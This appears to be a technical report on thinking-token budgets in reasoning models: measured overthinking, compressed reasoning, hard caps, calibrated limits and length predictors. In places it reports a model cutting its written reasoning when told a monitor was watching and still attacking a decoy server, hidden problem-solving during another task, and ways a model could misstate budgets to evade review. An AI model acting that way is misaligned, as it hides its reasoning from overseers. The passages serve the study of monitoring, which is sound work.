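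The news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses looping. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it's highly likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Tokens and seconds

The time a token takes depends on the hardware and on how busy it is. *Interoception* (2026), a Stanford course project by Harsh Singh, used a simulator in which a 4B model on one data-centre GPU took about 35 milliseconds per token. At that speed, 800 tokens take 28 seconds. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025), running a 14B model on four GPUs instead of one made it only about 1.7 times as fast, and 1.5B models ran slower on several GPUs than on one. The same study found that speculative decoding, in which a predictor that needs little compute guesses several tokens and the model checks them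 together, saved time without changing how many tokens the model wrote.

A system can also run several lines of reasoning in parallel and combine their answers, which multiplies the computation without a proportional increase in waiting time (*EdgeReasoning*, 2025). If four copies of a model each declare a budget of 800 tokens and use exactly that many, the customer pays for 3,200 tokens but may wait little longer than for 800.

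Agents also spend time on things that use no tokens, such as running tests. *AlphaDiana* (2026) timed 6,848 attempts for each of several agent systems and found no consistent relation between longer running time and higher accuracy.

*Realtime-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks where the situation changes while they think, and it uses separate clocks for tokens and time. The token clock advances the simulated world by n/κ seconds when the model generates n tokens, where κ is a fixed number of tokens per simulated second. If κ is 40, then 800 tokens always advance the simulated world by 20 seconds. The wall clock uses the actual time, so the same model can do better or worse depending on server speed.

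A budget stated in seconds might suit a user better, and Singh tested whether a model could follow one. Every 128 tokens, Qwen3-4B received an update on how many seconds had passed and how many remained, with an instruction to answer when time was nearly up. Without any training, the model took longer when it had more time, with a correlation of 0.79 between the budget and the time it took, but it solved only 15% of the number puzzles. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 55%, but the correlation fell to about zero and the model gave no answer on 42% of puzzles. The simulator calculated the seconds from the token count, so this was effectively a token budget in other units. On a real server, software would have to measure the time and report it to the model.

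### Thinking after the answer has settled

Many thinking tokens come after the model has reached the answer it will give. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured this in Qwen3.5-9B by interrupting its thinking every 2,048 tokens and making it answer. The answer was counted as fixed from the first interruption where it matched the answers at all later ones. After that point, the model produced 54% of its thinking tokens on a set of hard problems and 64% on a more varied set.

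Lorup then fine-tuned the model for two rounds, mostly on its own shortest correct solutions.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Concise-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 8,983 problems | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Average tokens generated | 11,600 | 7,600 |
| Thinking after the answer is fixed, hard set | 54% | 41% |
| Thinking after the answer is fixed, varied set | 64% | 48% |

About 86% of the thinking tokens saved had come after the model settled on its answer. So two versions of one model that use the same computation per token can reach the same accuracy with very different numbers of thinking tokens, and a budget of 8,000 tokens limits one more tightly than the other.

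Some of the late tokens, which Lorup calls "slack", may be useful. A check that confirms an answer leaves it unchanged, but its result isn't known beforehand. In hindsight, stopping each response once its answer was fixed would have kept every answer and used only 35–44% of the original model's tokens. But when Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three consecutive forced answers agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points. When both models could continue to 80,000 tokens, the shortened model also solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original.

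Extra thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this "harmful overthinking" and distinguish it from "verbose overthinking", which only wastes tokens. They took models that reason about images and had them give an answer after every step. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. R1-VL's score on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, would have risen from 52.8% to 68.5%.

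These gains are an upper limit, because finding the stopping point requires knowing the right answer. A model that changes its guess at every step will sometimes pass through the right answer by luck, and the method counts that as a solution it later lost. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but harmful overthinking was less common on those (11%) than on questions with free-form answers (24%). This is reasonable, though the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. Ordinary early stopping cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. A smaller declared budget might therefore save tokens without preventing these errors.

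Other measures of reasoning are also more informative than length. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) scored how efficiently the steps in a model's reasoning led to its conclusion, and found essentially no correlation between that score and the number of tokens (−0.05). *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measured the share of tokens for which the network's prediction keeps changing until its later layers. This share correlated strongly with accuracy on maths and science questions.

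### Reasoning better or stopping sooner

If a model gives a good answer after 500 tokens instead of 2,000, it may have reasoned more efficiently or just stopped sooner. Carlon and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by interrupting paired runs of the same question at the same token count and comparing the answers available at that point.

Their tests first confirm that thinking tokens usually help the model answer correctly. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% when its reasoning was cut off at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. The content of the reasoning also mattered, since replacing it with an equally long piece of reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points.

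The prompt that announced a token limit shortened Qwen3-14B's thinking but did little to improve its reasoning. At matched cut-offs, the prompt changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and by −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. The instruction to be concise and give an early usable answer did better. Among pairs in which both runs were still thinking at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, so it changed the reasoning as well as when it ended. Among pairs still thinking at 2,048 tokens, the difference was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

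For the GPT-OSS models, Carlon and colleagues also broke down the advantage of lower effort at 512 tokens. Cases where only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points, and cases where both runs were still thinking contributed between −1.0 and +3.2.

These interventions used prompts and settings, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with declared budgets. SelfBudgeter would be a good candidate. A researcher could prefill a budget of 400 tokens on some runs and 1,200 on others, cut both off at 300 tokens, and compare the accuracy of the answers. If they were equally accurate, the smaller budget would only make the model stop sooner.

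### Thinking in a reserved code

A model can also learn to fit more reasoning into each token. In *Thinking Without Words* (April 2026), Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo added new tokens to a model's vocabulary that had no meaning at first. The trained model writes a short string of these tokens in place of its usual written reasoning, then answers in ordinary language. In one example, 13 of them replace an eight-step calculation of a distance.

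The training forces the new tokens to carry information. The model first sees a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can draw on the written solution but the answer can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the new tokens. Next, the model is trained to produce the tokens from the question alone. After several rounds, reinforcement learning rewards strings of these tokens that lead to good answers.

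Ramji and colleagues report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, with comparable performance on maths, following instructions and questions that combine several facts. Each new token still takes one pass through the network, so the token count would still measure computation. But at that rate, a budget of 800 tokens would allow as much reasoning as about 9,300 ordinary ones, and someone who set the budget from the older model's behaviour would badly underestimate what the new one could do.

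Ordinary language can become denser too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Problems solved without written reasoning

A model that can solve a problem without writing any reasoning can still solve it with a thinking budget of zero. AISI estimated how hard such problems can be using a time horizon, the time a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. On competition maths with no written reasoning, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra figure covers only maths, and it may be too high because AISI couldn't rule out that some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data.

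Even so, the change between the two models matters to anyone who wants to use a budget to limit what a model can work out. A limit that kept Sol from solving a certain kind of problem might not restrict Astra at all, even though the budget setting and the number of tokens used would be the same.

Astra can also act without written reasoning. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. It wrote far fewer thinking tokens than it did without that warning, and at the highest effort settings it carried out some successful attacks with no thinking tokens.

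Text that isn't reasoning can also add computation. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer maths problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the researcher put meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, before the answer. A thinking budget wouldn't count this filler, because the model didn't have to write it as thinking.

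A tight budget would still restrict Astra on harder work. OpenAI selected maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens, then asked it to solve them secretly during a programming task. It solved some, but a monitor that could see everything it wrote always detected this. The model evidently needed to write out its working on problems like these, so a budget of a few hundred tokens would probably have prevented it from solving them.

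### What a perfectly kept budget would limit

If a model declares a budget for every request and never exceeds it, a company can use the token count to limit its costs and estimate waiting times without measuring the computation done. For 1,000 requests with declared budgets of 800 tokens each, it will pay for at most 800,000 thinking tokens. It can also estimate the waiting time if it has measured the speed of its own servers and leaves a margin for busy periods.

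The same budget would be a weak safety limit. A developer could test what one model can do within 800 tokens, but would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and whenever the prompt changed if the prompt could contain filler. The test would also have to cover the answer and any tool calls, since the model can move its reasoning there.

A large budget would not guarantee careful reasoning either. A model that declares 5,000 tokens for a medical question and uses all of them may have checked its answer twice, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, or padded the text to fill the budget. The user would have to read the reasoning or test the answers to find out which.

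## What would make a declared budget dependable?

A declared budget would be dependable if it predicted thinking length on new tasks, if training didn't reward the model for misstating it, and if software outside the model stopped the thinking when it ran past the budget. Researchers have already tested several versions of such software. Nobody seems to have combined it with a budget the model declares itself, so it is unknown how well the two would work together.

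### Five requirements

1. The ratio of realised to declared length has to stay within a known range on tasks the model didn't train on. SelfBudgeter's developers appear to report how closely it keeps to its budgets only for maths.

2. The intervention slope has to be high if anyone wants to change the length by changing the number. A forecast of waiting time doesn't need this.

3. The ratio has to stay stable when the context changes. Irrelevant text can cut a model's thinking by nearly half, and according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. A ratio measured on opening messages may therefore be wrong for the twentieth.

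4. Training must not reward misstatement. One untested option is to score the declaration against lengths from separate runs of the same question with no declaration in the context, so that padding can't improve the score. If each token over the declared number costs 0.95 and each token under it costs 0.05, the model does best by declaring a number that 95% of those runs stay within. That would suit an operator who needs a ceiling.

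5. Something other than the model has to enforce the limit. Even a model that meets the other four requirements will sometimes get stuck in a loop.

### Stopping the thinking from outside

NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes a hard cap for models that companies run on their own servers. At the limit, the software forces the end-of-thinking marker, which the operator can follow with words such as "Final answer:", and then switches off so the model can write its answer. By default, a model that is partway through a line at the limit may continue for up to another 10% of the limit. A limit of 800 tokens can therefore allow 880, so an operator who needs a strict maximum of 800 would have to set the limit to about 727.

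Cutting off the thinking can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 512 tokens for thinking and answer together on GSM8K. The model finished on 37.4% of problems and got 99.0% of those right. On the rest, a program searched the unfinished text for an answer and found the right one 31.8% of the time. Overall accuracy was 56.9% (0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%).

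The gap between finished and unfinished responses overstates the harm done by cutting responses off, because the problems that take longer are probably harder. A fairer comparison is with the same model on the same problems with thinking switched off, where it scored 93.1% under the same limit and used 152 tokens on average. With thinking on, it caught up only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens. The loss was greater for Qwen3.5-27B, which finished its thinking within 512 tokens on 0.7% of problems and scored 18.4%, compared with 95.5% without thinking. An operator whose cap would stop most responses would evidently do better to turn thinking off.

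Giving the answer its own limit, separate from the thinking, recovers part of the lost accuracy. Nie and colleagues passed the unfinished reasoning to the same model, with thinking off, to write an answer. They tested this on the MATH-500 problems that the model had failed to finish in a first attempt without thinking. Accuracy on those problems was 25.4 points higher than when thinking and answer shared one limit.

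### Reminders during the thinking

Reminding a model how much of its budget is left may help it finish before the cap. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models to use such reminders. The prompt states a budget, and software inserts a special token into the model's output after each eighth of the budget. With a budget of 800 tokens, a reminder appears every 100 tokens. Because the reminders mark fractions of the budget, the same eight special tokens work for a budget of any size.

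The models first learned from 41,000 worked solutions with the reminders in place. For each solution, the researchers set the budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50, so the examples usually ended slightly early. Reinforcement learning followed, with 70% of the reward for a correct answer, 15% for the format and 15% for length. The length part was

length reward = max(1 − γ × ((B − ℓ) / B)², 0)

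where B is the budget, ℓ is the realised length, and γ is 1 for a response within budget and 16 for one over it. On a budget of 800, a response of 700 tokens earns 0.98 of the length reward, one of 900 earns 0.75, and one of 1,000 earns nothing.

The table gives results for the 1.5B model on MATH-500. When a response reached the budget, software stopped it and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer, so the accuracy figures include these cut-off responses.

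| Budget | Finished within budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 87.4% |

The 2,000-token row is the most informative, because a budget of 10,000 would seldom restrict the model. SelfBudgeter reports that the same starting model averaged about 5,300 tokens on these problems. At 2,000, one response in five still needed the cap. After an earlier stage of training, 86.8% had finished without it. The researchers then trained on a mixture of budgets, which improved accuracy at 10,000 but reduced the share of responses that finished at 2,000.

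Reminders every eighth of the budget gave better accuracy than reminders every 50 or 250 tokens, or no reminders. Software could read the number from a model's own budget field and insert reminders to match, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Steering towards a target

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, leave the reasoning model unchanged and put a small predictor beside it. At the start of each paragraph of thinking, the predictor reads the model's activations. For every token that could come next, it estimates how much thinking would follow. Software then adjusts the model's probabilities:

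new probability ∝ model's probability × chance of finishing within the remaining budget

Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 60% and "So" 40%. The predictor estimates a 20% chance of finishing in time after "Wait" and a 90% chance after "So". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing in time gives 12% and 36%, which rescale to 25% for "Wait" and 75% for "So". As the budget runs down, words that open a new line of reasoning become less likely. The adjustment added 0.6% to the running time of a 7B model.

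The researchers compared this with cutting the thinking off, at settings where both methods used roughly the same number of thinking tokens on average. They trained the predictor only on maths, so the last three rows also show how it performs on unfamiliar subjects. TableBench problems require calculations from tables, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model and test | Full thinking | Cut off | Guided |
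|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 96.2%, 4,613 tokens | 90.2%, 2,545 tokens | 93.0%, 2,062 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.3%, 13,660 tokens | 43.3%, 4,010 tokens | 50.0%, 3,981 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA Diamond | 49.1%, 5,838 tokens | 39.9%, 1,895 tokens | 49.0%, 1,704 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 37.0%, 906 tokens | 22.4%, 379 tokens | 26.7%, 381 tokens |
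| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 26.9%, 3,509 tokens | 28.8%, 1,135 tokens | 29.4%, 1,138 tokens |

Guidance did better than the cut-off in every row, though on AIME the difference was two problems out of 30. On hard maths, both methods scored far below full thinking, so guidance can't make up for a budget that is much too small.

Guidance also doesn't guarantee that a response stays within budget. On MATH-500, at least 75% of responses did so at each setting, so up to a quarter went over. An operator could use guidance to keep most responses within budget and a hard cap to stop the rest. The model's own declared budget could serve as the target, but the researchers set the target themselves in every test.

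### What providers enforce

Current interfaces distinguish limits that software enforces from signals that the model can exceed. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the limit on total output as strict, while Anthropic's *Effort* calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI says its effort setting guides how much the model thinks, and it offers a separate cap on generated tokens. None of the controls in the table prompts the model to declare a budget.

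| Control | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, maximum tokens | Enforced | Thinking and answer in one request |
| Anthropic, effort | Advisory | All output, including tool calls |
| Anthropic, task budget | Advisory, with a countdown | A whole job, including tool results |
| Anthropic, thinking budget on older models | Advisory | Thinking |
| Anthropic, adaptive thinking | Chosen by the model | Whether and how long it thinks |
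| OpenAI, maximum output tokens | Enforced | All generated tokens |
| OpenAI, effort | Advisory | Thinking |
| Google, numeric thinking budget | Advisory | Thinking |
| NVIDIA, reasoning budget | Enforced, with the 10% extension | Thinking |
| NVIDIA, low effort | Advisory | Thinking |

Even simple advisory signals can fail. In Anthropic's tests, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking when effort was set to medium or higher. Such signals can also affect more than how long a model thinks. In an earlier version of its guidance on task budgets, Anthropic warned that a budget far too small for the job could lead Claude to decline it, reduce its scope or stop early.

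Anthropic recommends choosing a task budget by running a sample of tasks without one and starting from the 99th percentile of the tokens they used. This method relies on measured lengths, so the model doesn't have to predict them. Customers can also collect thinking lengths, because Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens with each response, even though it doesn't show the raw thinking.

### Turning a declaration into a cap

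An operator could use measured lengths to correct a model's declarations. Suppose the model declares a budget for each of 999 held-out tasks and then works without a tight cap. The operator divides each actual length by the declared budget and sorts the ratios. If the 950th smallest ratio is 1.4, the cap for a new task is 1.4 times the declared budget, so a declaration of 800 tokens gives a cap of 1,120.

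This method is a form of conformal prediction. If the new task comes from the same source as the other 999, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 950th of the old ratios, in which case the model finishes before the cap. This holds even if the model's forecasts are dishonest or inaccurate, though poor forecasts lead to a larger multiplier.

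The 95% is an average over all tasks. If four fifths of the tasks are easy and finish 98.75% of the time, the remaining fifth could finish only 80% of the time (0.8 × 98.75% + 0.2 × 80% = 95%). A single multiplier may also be wrong for some declared budgets. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B overshot the smallest requested budget on average and undershot the largest. If declared budgets followed the same pattern, the operator would need separate multipliers for small and large ones.

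Leaving out runs that never finish can make the cap too low. Suppose 60 of the 999 runs hit the limit the operator used while collecting the data, so their true ratios are unknown. If they would have had the highest ratios, the 95th percentile of the other 939 is only the 893rd lowest of all 999, and the cap would stop about 11% of new responses instead of 5%. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, handle such runs with methods from survival analysis, which count each one as lasting at least until the limit. But with more than 5% unfinished, the operator would have to rerun those tasks with a higher limit to measure the 95th percentile directly.

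The 95% figure stops holding when the tasks change. If the operator calibrates on maths problems and users then submit debugging tasks, a quarter of the responses might run past 1.4 times their declared budget. The software would still stop a response that declared 800 tokens at 1,120, but it would cut off 25% of responses instead of 5%, and many of those would have poor answers or none.

An inflated declaration weakens the limit on token use. Suppose an update leads the model to declare 1,600 tokens for work that takes 800. The cap rises to 2,240, so more responses finish, but a response stuck in a loop can now use twice as many tokens as before. If the model instead declares 400, the cap falls to 560 and would stop a typical 800-token response halfway through its checks. If the model doubles every declaration, recalibration fixes the problem by lowering the multiplier to 0.7, which returns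 the cap to 0.7 × 1,600 = 1,120. The danger is that the model's declarations change after calibration or are inflated only on some tasks. An operator should therefore add a fixed maximum that the model can't raise.

An operator would also need to check whether caps based on declarations reserve fewer tokens than a single fixed cap. Suppose a fixed cap of 3,000 tokens on every task would let 95% of responses finish, and caps based on declarations would achieve the same with an average of 1,700. The declarations would then save an average of 1,300 tokens of reserved capacity per request. If those caps also averaged 3,000, the operator could ignore the declarations. No published study seems to have made this comparison or tested a calibrated cap on a model that declares its own budget.

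### Comparing the declaration with a second estimate

Recalibration reveals a problem only after enough tasks have gone wrong. A second estimate of thinking length, made without using the model's stated budget, could reveal the problem sooner and help explain it.

Several outside predictors could supply a dependable budget. In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 82,000 parameters on 200 examples of reasoning. The network uses the reasoning model's activations over the last eight tokens to estimate what fraction of the thinking remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Software fits a straight line to these estimates and extends it to zero to predict the total length. If the line has fallen to 0.75 after 200 tokens, the predicted length is 800 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the error in predicted length was less than half that of the baseline.

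The estimate to compare with a declared budget should come from activations recorded just before the model writes the number, so that the predictor can't simply read the number from them. Later activations would still be useful for detecting a response that has departed from its budget.

The table shows what different combinations could mean, with invented lengths.

| Declared | Second estimate | Realised | Possible explanations |
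|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 800 | An accurate forecast, which may or may not control the length |
| 800 | 2,000 | 2,000 | A poor forecast by the model, or training that rewarded low numbers |
| 2,000 | 800 | 800 | Training that rewarded high numbers, or a deliberate safety margin |
| 800 | 800 | 2,000 | A loop, or an obstacle that appeared during the work |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | Less checking than usual, or reasoning moved into the answer |
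| 800 | 2,000 | 800 | A declaration that shortened the thinking, reasoning moved into the answer, or a bad second estimate |
| 2,000 | 800 | 2,000 | A declaration that lengthened the thinking, perhaps through padding, or a bad second estimate |

A single disagreement means little, because length varies so much between runs of the same question. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, three runs of Qwen3-8B on one number-theory problem took 1,478, 3,032 and more than 4,096 tokens. For this reason, the method in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates its length estimate at every token. An operator would have to look for combinations that became more common over hundreds of requests, and count tokens in the answer and tool calls as well as the thinking.

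Researchers have tested parts of this check by comparing outside estimates with realised lengths, and SelfBudgeter's declarations with its realised lengths. Nobody appears to have compared all three on a model that declares a thinking budget, or tested the explanations in the table. Prefilling a different number on some of the flagged questions would help tell the explanations apart. Developers should also keep the second estimate out of the training reward, because a model rewarded for making the two estimates agree might learn to change the activations that the predictor uses.

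### How much assurance each use needs

A display of expected waiting time needs only calibration, because the user loses little if it shows 30 seconds and the answer takes 45. The operator can convert the corrected declaration to seconds using the server's measured speed, then update the display during the work with a predictor such as Fuel Gauge. A range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

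Scheduling can also tolerate errors if the software can recover from them. A server that reserves too little memory for a response can assign more, with some loss of efficiency. Yang and colleagues used their predictions to reserve memory in advance and needed 13 times fewer allocations on GPQA Diamond. Declarations that put requests in roughly the right order may be accurate enough for grouping them. The operator should still compare declarations with an outside predictor, which might work better.

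A token limit has to be enforced across the whole job. Anthropic's maximum applies to each request, so an agent that makes 20 requests with a maximum of 16,000 tokens each could generate 320,000. The customer's software has to add up the tokens across requests and stop the job when the total reaches the limit. It shouldn't let the agent extend the limit, because Ramp's agents readily approved their own spending. The customer should set the total, though the model's declared budgets can help divide it between tasks.

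Safety monitoring is the most demanding use of a declared budget, which could at most give reviewers a reason to look more closely. Suppose a monitor flags every response that passes 1.4 times its declared length, and one response in 10,000 involves something dangerous. Ordinary variation would produce about 500 flags in 10,000 responses, so even if the dangerous response were always flagged, reviewers would have to find it among those harmless ones. A model trying to avoid review could also declare a large budget and stay within it. Anyone relying on the signal would first need to test whether the model misstates its budget when it gains by doing so, and would need to monitor what the model writes and does whatever budget it declares.
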